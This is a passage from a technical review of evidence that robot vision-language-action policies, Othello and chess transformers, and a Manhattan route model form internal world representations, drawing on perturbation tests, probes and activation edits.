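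Fei and colleagues tested adding objects separately from moving them. Five of the models, including π0, did nearly as well with extra objects on the table, but moving the target object reduced success much more. Zhou and colleagues moved the target object progressively further from its usual place. Success for OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero soon after the displacement passed 0.2 simulator units (probably metres), while a newer model, π0.5, still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4. The arm tended to go to the object's usual place.

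Success falls as the object is moved further, reaching zero at 20 centimetres, which is a long way on a small table. In Fei and colleagues' tests, π0 still succeeded 70% of the time when they added objects or moved the target. But where the arm goes when it fails is informative, because an arm that goes to the object's old position isn't following the object.

Zhou and colleagues also removed the salad dressing, and the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood. No demonstration showed what to do when the object is missing, so the policy could have registered the bottle's absence and still had no better movement to make. This makes the result weaker evidence that the policy represents the scene poorly.

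The models use their cameras. When Fei and colleagues gave three of them only black images, their success rates fell almost to zero. With just the main camera blacked out, the three still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time using the wrist camera. A policy that replayed a memorized movement wouldn't need either camera. Black images resemble nothing in the training data, so they might also disrupt a policy that makes little use of vision, but that wouldn't easily explain the results with the wrist camera.

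### Whether the models use the instruction

Rewording the instruction lowered performance less than most other changes did, which could mean that the models process language well or that they make little use of the instruction. To test this, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and it did about as well as before on the Object suite but much worse on Long. Zhou and colleagues replaced a request to put the salad dressing in a basket with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the arm made nearly the same movement as usual.

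Neither test alone can show that a model is unable to read instructions. If a layout has only ever had one task, doing that task is the best guess when the instruction is missing or meaningless. Fei and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which they asked for a different task in the same scene. For example, they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup and made that the new goal. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually still went for the original object.

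In March 2026, Hou and Zhao extended this method to 59 new tasks. They gave each one the same layout as an original LIBERO task and checked in the simulator that the robot could physically do the new task. π0.5 attempted each task 20 times.

| What the instruction changed | Number of tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original tasks) | 40 | 93.8% |
| Which kind of object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
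| Where to put it | 13 | 0% |
| Which of several objects of the same kind to pick up | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

π0.5 failed all 260 attempts to put an object somewhere new. But it can't have been ignoring the instruction completely. On the Object suite, it completed every original task and 37.7% of the new ones. A policy that ignored the words would behave the same way in both cases and would almost always do the original task.

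LIBERO usually has one task per layout, but Hou and Zhao count ten tasks that share a scene, apparently the ten in the Goal suite. A policy that ignored the instruction could average at most 10% on these, and π0.5 scored 97%. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, found that rewording instructions lowered success rates most on the Goal suite. π0.5 fell from 99% to 71% there but stayed at about 90% or higher on the other three suites. Another model, VLANeXt, also had its largest drop on Goal, from 98% to 50%.

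We would expect this if the models learned to depend on the words mainly where the image didn't determine the task. But Fei and colleagues report one result that doesn't fit this explanation. A blank instruction caused a significant drop in OpenVLA-OFT's performance only on the Long suite, although without words the model should have been unable to tell the Goal tasks apart.

Further evidence that a model can depend on its instruction came in May 2026. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, trained π0.5 and a smaller model, ACT, on 100 demonstrations of each of 28 simulated tasks. They trained separate policies for one-armed and two-armed robots, then corrupted the instructions. For the two-armed π0.5, they report these average falls in success, relative to its normal level:

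- 63.6% with a paraphrase of the instruction
- 72.2% with no instruction
- 87.8% with the instruction for a different task
- 91.2% with random English words

ACT's success hardly changed under any of these conditions, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that it simply ignores the instruction.

So π0.5's movements clearly depended on the words. It is less clear that they depended on the meaning, since the policy's success rate fell by nearly two thirds when the instruction was paraphrased. Its normal success rate with two arms was also only 12.6%, compared with 44.5% for ACT. A policy that ignores language can therefore do better than one that uses it, as long as the scenes show which task to do. But the two models differ in other ways too, such as ACT's lack of earlier training on images and text, so the comparison can't show why only π0.5 came to depend on the instruction.

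### What a failure shows about the representation

A model can fail when the scene changes because its encoding lacks the necessary information, because the later layers don't use that information, or because they use it correctly but still can't produce the right movement.

Moving the camera can make a policy fail even if its encoder locates every object in the image. When the camera is fixed during training, the policy can learn to map each point in the image to a point on the table. After the camera moves, that mapping sends the arm to the wrong place. The model needs to represent the camera's position, or at least the object's position relative to the gripper, but demonstrations recorded with a fixed camera do little to train it to do so.

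An unfamiliar starting pose raises the same difficulty as compounding error, since a policy may perceive the arm's position correctly but have no example of how to continue from there. The failure is different when an object has been moved and the arm goes straight to the old location. Either the policy's representation lacks the object's current position or the policy doesn't use it, and a probe for that position could distinguish the two.

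Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tried to separate choosing an object from handling it. In 50 simulated tasks, they recorded whether the gripper came close to the right object, whether it grasped that object and whether the robot finished the task. One of the models they tested was a version of π0 fine-tuned on BridgeV2, a large collection of robot demonstrations.

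| Tasks for π0 | Reached the right object | Grasped it | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Object to pick up absent from BridgeV2 | 93.8% | 64.2% | 49.3% |
| Object to put it on absent from BridgeV2 | 100% | 66.1% | 24.4% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 82.9% | 61.1% | 25.2% |
| Extra objects and an indirect description | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the models often identify the right action but can't carry it out. The first row supports this only in part, because the gap between reaching the object and finishing the task was already 51 points before anything changed. Much of the gap is therefore ordinary clumsiness. The simplest scenes also contain just two objects, one to pick up and one to put it on, so reaching the right one is not a demanding test of recognition. In the hardest scenes, the models often failed to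 choose the right object. When the instruction described a carrot as a rabbit's favourite vegetable and a toy rabbit was on the table, π0 often disturbed the wrong object.

Even so, these results show that π0 can sometimes use an object's position. Each task had 24 arrangements of the scene, and π0 usually brought the gripper to the right object. After training on LIBERO, where objects barely move, a model of the same design moved the gripper to the object's old position. Most likely, π0 can learn to follow objects, but LIBERO's demonstrations don't require it to.

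### Whether varied training repairs the failures

If redundant demonstrations cause the failures, more varied ones should help. Fei and colleagues tested this by replaying LIBERO's recorded movements in altered scenes and keeping the runs that still succeeded. They retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 of these runs. The results below come from their test tasks, with the easiest removed.

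| What changed in the test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Blur or fog | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Objects added or moved | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Instruction wording | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 21.7% | 30.3% |

Replaying a recorded movement under a new camera teaches the model to keep the movement the same when only the camera view changes. It can't teach the model to move differently, and the new data contained no changed starting poses. The pattern of improvement fits this explanation well. The camera result is less general than it looks because the training views were only 5 degrees from the test views. It also doesn't show where the original fault lies, unless the encoder stays frozen during retraining.

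Language was harder to repair. Hou and Zhao collected about 150 scripted demonstrations for each of 16 new tasks and used them to fine-tune π0.5:

- Training on a single new task raised success on it from 4% to 90%, but a policy with only one task needs no language.
- Training on five new tasks and one original raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%.
- Combining the same five with all 40 original tasks gave only 4%.
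- Training on all 16 new tasks alone reduced success on them from 26% to 6%, and adding the 40 original tasks brought it back to 27.5%.

They used a single consumer graphics card and trained a small set of added weights, so a larger effort might do better. But their results show that adding a few instructions to a large, redundant set of demonstrations may not be enough.

*PERTURBOT* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) compared adding more training data with changing the kind of data, using a real robot that had to put a named object into a named container in 50 new arrangements. After ordinary fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, the π0.5 model succeeded 42% of the time, and doubling the demonstrations raised this only to 48%. Success rose to 84% when the group went back to 500 demonstrations but added irrelevant objects to the wrist-camera images, more detailed instructions, and pieces of random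 and failed movements labelled with what the arm actually did.

In separate trials, an object held near the wrist camera distracted the ordinary policy 68% of the time and the retrained one 20% of the time. After closing the gripper on nothing, the ordinary policy still lifted the arm in 82% of trials, and the retrained one did so in 24%.

A policy can also become harder to distract by losing useful information. Without its wrist camera, π0.5 went for the distracting object only 12% of the time, but it also found the object named in the instruction only 48% of the time, down from 88%. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a score that combines two kinds of intervention on recorded observations. One kind, such as adding an object out of the arm's way, should leave the action unchanged. The other, such as naming a different object, should change it by a known amount. If R is the size of the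 unwanted response relative to the normal action, and S is the share of the required change that the policy makes, the score is:

GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores the input has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores 0. A policy with R = 0.2 that makes half of the required change scores 0.62. Across 36 trained policies, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding failures in the targeted trials, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary success rate. These results need independent confirmation, because the same group designed the training, the score and the trials around the same shortcuts.

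Newer models also do better on the altered LIBERO tasks. In Higham and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded about 80% of the time with changed starting poses and 69% with changed cameras, averaged over the four suites. The original π0 scored 7% and 16% on similar changes a year earlier. Some of the recent progress may come from fitting the new benchmark. VLANeXt's design, for example, came from comparing many alternatives on LIBERO-Plus.

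### When the robot succeeds but moves differently

A change to the scene may affect how a robot moves even when it still completes its task. In October 2026, Higham and colleagues compared successful attempts at original and altered tasks, measuring how long they took, how much the gripper opened and closed, and how jerky the motion was. When only the background textures changed on the Spatial suite, π0.5's success rate fell only slightly, from 98.8% to 97.1%, but its successful attempts typically took 10% longer and involved 26% more gripper movement. Background textures don't affect how to pick up a bowl, so the difference shows that the policy's movements depended on something they shouldn't have.

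Two models with the same success rate can also differ in how their performance changes when the scene does. For the Spatial suite, the table shows the typical change in successful attempts when the camera moved.

| | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the changed camera | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Jerkiness of the gripper's path | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Gripper opening and closing | +37.8% | +2.5% |

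In one of π0.5's successful attempts, the robot dropped the bowl and picked it up again. Across 63 combinations of model, suite and change, larger falls in success tended to go with larger changes in motion, but the rank correlation was at most 0.56. The motion figures leave out failed attempts, so if a change turns the clumsiest attempts into failures, the remaining successes can look smoother than the policy's behaviour as a whole.

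## Models trained on Othello and chess games

A robot arm trained on LIBERO's demonstrations can succeed while using little of the scene. It is harder for a network to predict moves in a board game without representing the board, because game records list only the moves, and whether a move is legal depends on where the pieces are. Several groups have trained networks to predict the next move from such records and found that the networks represent the state of the board internally.

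### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times after it is played, so the list of moves doesn't directly show its current colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. Othello-GPT is a small, eight-layer transformer, the kind of network used in chatbots. It receives each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game. The researchers gave it no rules, no board and no information about which squares are neighbours.

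One copy of the network learned from human championship games and another from games in which a program chose legal moves at random, so only the first copy imitated people. The probes in the table used the network's internal activations to classify each square as black, white or empty, and the figures are for the layer where the probes were most accurate.

| | Championship games | Random games | Untrained network |
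|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | about 112,000 | 20 million | none |
| Most probable move is illegal | 5.17% | 0.01% | 93.29% |
| Squares misread by a linear probe | 23.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Squares misread by a two-layer probe | 9.4% | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The network can't have learned to make legal moves by memorizing games. Li and colleagues retrained it on the random games, leaving out every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its rate of illegal moves rose only to 0.02%.

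The untrained network is a useful baseline for interpreting the probe results because its random weights preserve some of the move record. A linear probe of that record alone could identify which squares are occupied, since tracking flips is necessary only for determining the colours. In the later paper on world models, Li and colleagues count a representation as learned only if an equally simple probe could not have read it directly from the network's input.

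To test whether the network uses this board to choose moves, the Othello-GPT researchers adjusted the code partway through the computation until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the adjustment in every later layer, because those layers otherwise partly restored the original board. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

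With the edit, the network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without it. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Training can't have included those boards, so the result is hard to explain unless the network works out legal moves from its internal encoding of the board.

The evidence is weaker for the copy of the network trained on human games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that this copy usually failed to treat two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board. When the testers forced it to deviate from its preferred moves, it failed immediately, while the copy trained on random games continued almost perfectly. A network can therefore predict a legal move almost 95% of the time and still track the board badly. The difference between the copies may be due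 to the amount of data rather than the use of human games, since the other copy was trained on about 180 times as many games.

### Mine and yours

Because the linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's encoding of the board is essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the poor results to the choice of labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move), "yours" or empty. These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% for linear probes that used the labels black, white and empty.

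A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, and that isn't enough to convert one set of labels into the other:

| Whose disc | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | White |
| Yours | White | Black |

If a code contains one number for whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" and another for whose turn it is, applying a cut-off to a weighted sum of the two can correctly label the disc black or white in at most three of the four cases. A probe with a second layer can get all four right. The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the game because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

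Linear probes for colour read 79.6% of squares correctly in the trained network and 73.3% in the untrained one. Someone who had tried only these probes might have concluded that the network had barely learned the board. Nanda and colleagues describe this danger as "projecting our preconceptions". It also applies to robots, since a policy might encode a cup's position relative to the gripper, and a simple probe for the cup's position on the table could miss this.

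Labelling squares "yours" or "mine" made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. The predicted moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Edits that erased a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

Later work has supported the finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found highly similar board features in all of them. The result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one design, though similarity alone doesn't show that the models use those features. *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026) compared Othello-GPT's probes with baselines that track who played on each square and when, but never flip a disc. The case for a world model was strongest with the "mine" and "yours"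 labels.

### Chess games between people

The poor results from championship Othello left open whether a network could learn the board from human games. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already used prompts to test whether chess networks track the position, but did not examine their internal codes. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the collection of human Othello games was too small. He trained two networks on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, feeding in the written moves one character at a time.

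The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, with draws counting as half a win. In a sample of 100 games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece. They were correct for 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network of the same design. He then tested whether the network used this representation of the board. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece the network was about to move, subtracted the representation of that piece from the network's activations without changing the written record of the game, and sampled five new moves.

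| | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The edit evidently changed how the network treated other pieces as well. If it had only stopped the network from moving the removed piece, the share of moves legal without that piece would have risen in much the same way, but the share legal on the real board also fell. Since 92.0% of the moves were legal with the piece removed and only 85.4% were legal on the real board, at least 6.6% must have been legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen moving onto the vacated square. The edit also did some damage, because nearby pawns became less distinct in the code and 8% of the moves were illegal even on the edited board.

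The network also encoded information about players' Elo ratings, which are higher for stronger players. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Leaving out the players in between made the task easier. A player's rating doesn't affect which moves are legal or best, but it helps predict which moves that player will make, including mistakes.

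To change this estimate, Karvonen took the average code from 2,000 games by stronger players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weaker ones, and added the difference to the network's code. In games from the normal starting position, the network's score against Stockfish rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the difference instead reduced the score to 11.9%.

The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where adding the difference between the averages raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players, so the network had probably been predicting weak moves to match. Much of its bad play in these games came from imitating weak players rather than from representing the board inaccurately. The difference may also contain things other than skill, such as the openings that stronger players prefer.

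A network's internal encoding of the board can work in ordinary games and still fail in unusual ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for legal move sequences that would lead chess networks, including one trained on 16 million Lichess games, to predict an illegal move. For most of the networks, at least one search method succeeded almost every time. The paper concludes that the networks' world models are "not sound". This result is evidence against sufficiency, the third claim that "represents" can cover. It does not undermine Karvonen's evidence for presence and use, because an adversary needs to cause only one mistake per game and can steer towards positions that people rarely reach.

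### Why these games favour a board code

The evidence that the models represent the board comes from probes and edits in both games, and the nature of the task helps explain why these succeeded. In Othello, a disc at one edge can determine whether a move at the opposite edge is legal. The next move depends on the position at every turn, so each game supplies up to 60 training examples that test knowledge of different parts of the board. The record of moves also contains everything needed to reconstruct the position, unlike a driving log that omits a siren the driver heard.

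Random games also remove the habits that a network could exploit. Human players repeat openings and favour certain squares, so a network can often guess a legal move because it is common. When a program picks moves at random, few positions recur after the opening, and the games contain no shortcut like the brake lamp or a car's current speed. The best evidence in Othello therefore comes from a network that imitated a player with no strategy. Karvonen needed millions of human games to get comparable results in chess.

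Minimizing the training loss doesn't require representing the complete board. If eight moves are legal and the program generating the games chooses among them at random, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A representation that lists only those eight squares reaches that loss just as well as a representation of the whole board. The board may be the easiest way to work out the list, but keeping it afterwards doesn't lower the loss.

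### A board assembled from local rules

Nanda and colleagues found signs that Othello-GPT doesn't always work out the board before it finds the legal moves. They checked which layer first gave the correct board and which first gave the correct legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when they checked only the squares that make the moves legal. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so simpler rules could be enough to predict them. But editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions to match in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use both its representation of the board and simpler rules.

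*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) traced parts of the network's computation in detail and argued that it builds its representation of the board from many separate rules. For example, when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, but later layers then correct it. Other neurons each detect a few arrangements that make one particular move legal. The researchers could not rule out that the network also uses a more compact method.

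This is a strange way to follow a game. A person updates the board after each move, but a transformer can't do that for long. When it processes a move, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers for previous moves, so the finished board from the last turn isn't available in time to be the starting point for this one. A model with eight layers therefore can't make 60 updates in sequence. One commenter on the post thought a collection of local rules might be close to the best this design can do.

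The local rules explain how the network computes its representation of the board, and they don't contradict the finding that it has one. But they weaken the case for expecting that representation to be accurate in unfamiliar positions. A network that learns a separate rule for each part of the board needs examples for each part, and it may have seen too few of a rare arrangement. In their paper on world models, Li and colleagues accept that Othello-GPT combines its world model with "brittle heuristics".

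### Testing what the network carries over to new tasks

A stronger challenge came from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They reasoned that if a network has learned a world model, it should rely on that model when it learns something new from a few examples. They call their method an inductive bias probe, though it tests behaviour and doesn't read the network's code. For Othello, it works like this:

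1. Give every possible board a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Fine-tune the network on a small set of game records, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. Collect the network's predictions for other game records.
4. Repeat with new random labels.

The network should always make the same prediction for two records that lead to the same board, whatever the labels, and should often make different predictions for records that lead to different boards. Each property has its own score because a network that predicted 0 for everything would score perfectly on the first and fail the second.

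In their main example, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied nonsensical laws of gravity, which changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes this failure to a set-up that divided space into thousands of bins, which the network initially treated as unrelated symbols, and that let small errors accumulate. So the failure may be due more to that design than to learning from prediction in general.

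The Othello scores compare networks trained to predict moves with untrained networks that received only the fine-tuning. Each score has a maximum of 1.

| Type of network | Same board, same prediction: untrained | Trained on moves | Different boards, different predictions: untrained | Trained on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
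| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

In four of the five designs, learning to predict moves made the network treat records of the same board more alike, which is an improvement. In all five, it also made the network treat different boards more alike, which is a loss. The transformer, the design used in Othello-GPT, was the only one that got worse on the second measure without improving on the first.

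Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards with the same legal moves. When they compared pairs of different boards, every network's predictions were more alike for pairs with the same legal moves. They also fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The training loss permits this grouping. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a similar grouping of street intersections in a network trained on routes.

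These results are compatible with probes reading 99.6% of squares correctly, because the two methods test different things. A code can contain the complete board alongside the legal moves, the order of play and other information, and a network fine-tuned on a few examples may come to rely on any of these. If it relies on the order of play, it will make different predictions for two move sequences that lead to the same board, even though a probe could read that board from both. The edits show that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to choose moves, while the low scores suggest that networks of this kind don't readily use it for anything else.

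The comparison isn't exact, because Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks. They say in one place that the most probable move is legal about 90% of the time, and in another that it is legal nearly 100% of the time. If the lower figure is right, their networks had learned the game much less well than the network Li and Nanda examined.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) distinguishes using an acquired representation from being able to acquire new ones. It accepts the Othello results as evidence of the first, within the game, but not of the second. The distinction matters in practice. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their networks to report which colour had more discs on the board, or more along its edges, the networks that scored better on the random-label test also learned these tasks better.

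## A model trained on routes through Manhattan

Before the work on random board labels, Vafa's group trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan to see whether they would recover the city's street map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) concluded that the models had not come close to recovering it. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside one of the same models and found an accurate map. Their measurements mostly don't contradict the earlier ones, but the two groups disagree about whether a model's routes can show what map it has.

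### Routes that nobody drove

The researchers started with records of New York taxi rides from early 2014, which give only the points where passengers got in and out. They matched each point to the nearest of 4,580 intersections and computed a route between them. One set of routes uses the shortest path, and another uses the shortest path after a program has added random traffic delays to the streets. The largest set doesn't use the taxi records. For each of its routes, a program picked a starting intersection and a length at random, then took a random street at every intersection, and the place where the route stopped counts as its destination.

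None of the routes come from human drivers, so the case can't show what a network learns from copying people. But the random walks, like the random Othello games, contain no habits that a network could exploit.

Each training example lists the origin, the destination, the turns as compass directions such as N or SW, and an end marker. The model learns to predict the next item in the list. It never receives coordinates or the names of the intersections between the origin and the destination. The random-walk model has about 1.5 billion weights and trained on 91 million routes.

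The models did very well by the usual standards. When a model was given an unfinished route, its most probable next turn was legal more than 99% of the time. Between 96% and 99% of the complete routes the models generated were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time.

### Two stricter tests

Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has a map if it can produce them without one. Vafa's group illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

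Their own tests check more of the route ahead. Suppose a town has eight intersections in two rows, A to D above E to H, with two-way streets between neighbours. The routes "east, south" and "south, east" both lead from A to F. If the destination is also the same, a driver can continue in the same ways after either route. A model with the right map should therefore accept the same continuations after both, and the compression test checks whether it does.

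The distinction test compares routes that lead to different places. A driver can go west, east or south from both B and C, so no single turn distinguishes them. But "east, east" is possible only from B, so a model with the right map should accept it from B and reject it from C.

A model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. For the compression test, the model generates 30 complete continuations after one route in a pair. The pair passes if the model also accepts all 30 after the other route, and the score is the share of pairs that pass. The distinction test measures recall, the share of real differences between two places that the model reproduces, and precision, the share of the differences it produces that are real.

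| Training routes | Position read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with random delays | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model told places apart almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests. Those tests are very demanding because every turn in every continuation must clear the threshold. If each continuation has 50 turns, 30 of them contain 1,500 turns, and a model with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of falling short at each turn would pass only about 47% of the time. When the researchers checked continuations of a single turn, the random-walk model scored 100%.

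The model still did poorly with a looser threshold. When the cut-off was lowered from 1% to one in a million, its compression score rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11 because it then accepted nearly every move at every location.

### The map drawn from the model's routes

The researchers drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied, to make its errors visible. The model generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and a program traced them on a plan that showed the real intersections but no streets. The program drew the real street when a turn matched one, and when a turn was impossible it invented the street that let the rest of the route continue for longest. The resulting map has streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets in between.

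Every impossible turn adds a false street to the drawing, so even a low error rate could ruin it when the model's own map is nearly perfect. To test this, the researchers took correct routes and changed random turns in them at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the model's routes. This control is useful, but it covers only errors scattered at random. If the model's estimate of its position sometimes jumped to the wrong intersection, it would make turns that suited that intersection. Those errors would follow a pattern that random changes don't reproduce, even if the model's map were perfect.

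The researchers also forced detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's turn with the legal turn to which the model had assigned the lowest probability. Detours at 1% of steps reduced the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and detours at 10% of steps reduced it to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93% of the time when half the steps were detours, but only 51% when three quarters were.

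Vafa's group concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". They defined recovery by behaviour, so a model has recovered the map if it accepts every legal route and no others. Later work sometimes restated the result as a fact about the model's internal states. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that such models frequently fail to encode the network's global structure "in their latent states". The map that Vafa's group drew can't establish that, because they made it entirely from the model's outputs.

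### What the random-walk model encodes

Beckmann and colleagues ran the random-walk model on routes and recorded its code at every step. For each intersection, they averaged the codes from all visits to it and subtracted the overall average. They then read the model's position on held-out routes by finding the closest of these intersection codes. This method identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and a linear probe did slightly worse.

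That adds little to the 2024 probe, which had already read the position correctly 99% of the time. The new evidence comes from changing the encoded position. The researchers chose pairs of intersections one turn away from the same destination, for example one just south of it and one just west. They gave the model a route ending at the southern intersection, where the correct turn is north. They then subtracted that intersection's code, added the western one's, and checked whether the model now turned east.

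After the edit, the model made the turn that suited its new encoded position in 93% of 200 trials. It never made that turn without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when the researchers used the codes of random intersections. Across almost 25,000 trials, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test. So the model uses the code to choose turns. However, the routes in these trials were only one turn long, so we don't know how dependably the model uses the code late in a long drive.

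To test whether the model represents the streets between intersections, Beckmann and colleagues added one intersection's code, gave the model a turn, and measured which of 4,516 intersection codes grew most at the next step. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They also trained probes to predict which intersection each turn would lead to. For starting intersections left out of training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

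The model's codes also reflect geography. A simple readout predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections almost perfectly from these codes, but much less accurately from those of an untrained network. The researchers have not shown that the model uses these coordinates.

### A direction signal

Beckmann and colleagues found that the model has a signal, separate from its map, that encodes the direction from the current position to the destination. They call this signal a goal compass. When they set it to a chosen bearing, the model's next 12 turns took it in that direction with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, more than 99% of the turns were still legal, but the share of routes that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing an equally large random part of the code made no difference.

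Even a model trained on random walks has a compass, because a route's end point carries information about its earlier steps. Someone who takes three random steps along a straight street and ends up one block east must have gone east twice and west once. The first step was east in two of the three possible orders, so knowing the destination raises the chance of a first step east from 50% to 67%. A model that predicts random walks well therefore has to take account of where the destination is.

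### How overlapping codes cause illegal turns

The model would need 4,516 dimensions to keep the codes for all 4,516 intersections at right angles to one another. It has 1,600, and 90% of the variation among the codes lies in 244 of them. The codes therefore overlap, which is called superposition. The angle between an intersection's code and the most similar other code averages 48 degrees, so a signal for one intersection also activates the most similar code at about cos 48° ≈ 0.67 of its strength.

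This does no harm while the signal is strong. At a signal strength of 450, the correct intersection leads its closest rival by 0.33 × 450 ≈ 150. The stray activity in the code is typically around 50, so it rarely closes the gap. Beckmann and colleagues measured values close to these where the model's position was correct. In the worst group of failures, the median signal was only 171, which reduces the lead to about 57. Stray activity of the usual size can then put the wrong intersection ahead, and the model favours turns that are legal there but may be impossible at the real intersection.

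The signal is weakest when a route is already long and the destination is still far away. Training contained almost no such situations. In routes like the training data, only 0.1% of steps came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go. The share was 5.4% in the routes used to draw the map, whose end points were typically 32 moves apart instead of 9. When one of these longer routes ended in an illegal turn, it did so at such a step 57% of the time. An illegal turn was therefore about 24 times as likely at such a step as at any other.

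The reason the signal weakens is only partly clear. In most cases, replacing the destination with a more distant one was enough to weaken the signal, even when the route so far stayed the same. The researchers don't know what purpose the weakening serves, if any.

A single forced turn did not measurably disturb the position signal. But repeated forced detours keep the route long and the destination distant, because the least likely turn usually leads away from the destination. They also produce sequences of turns that are very improbable under the training data. All three conditions go with a weaker signal.

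Many of the model's mix-ups have no visible effect. It represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly, and if it mistakes one for another, its next turn is still legal. The model also works out each new position from several recent ones, so a mistake often corrects itself. In about two thirds of cases, the position was right again within five moves.

Grouping by legal turns was part of the case against the Othello networks' world models. In this model, such grouping coexists with codes that distinguish almost every intersection, and it makes errors less harmful.

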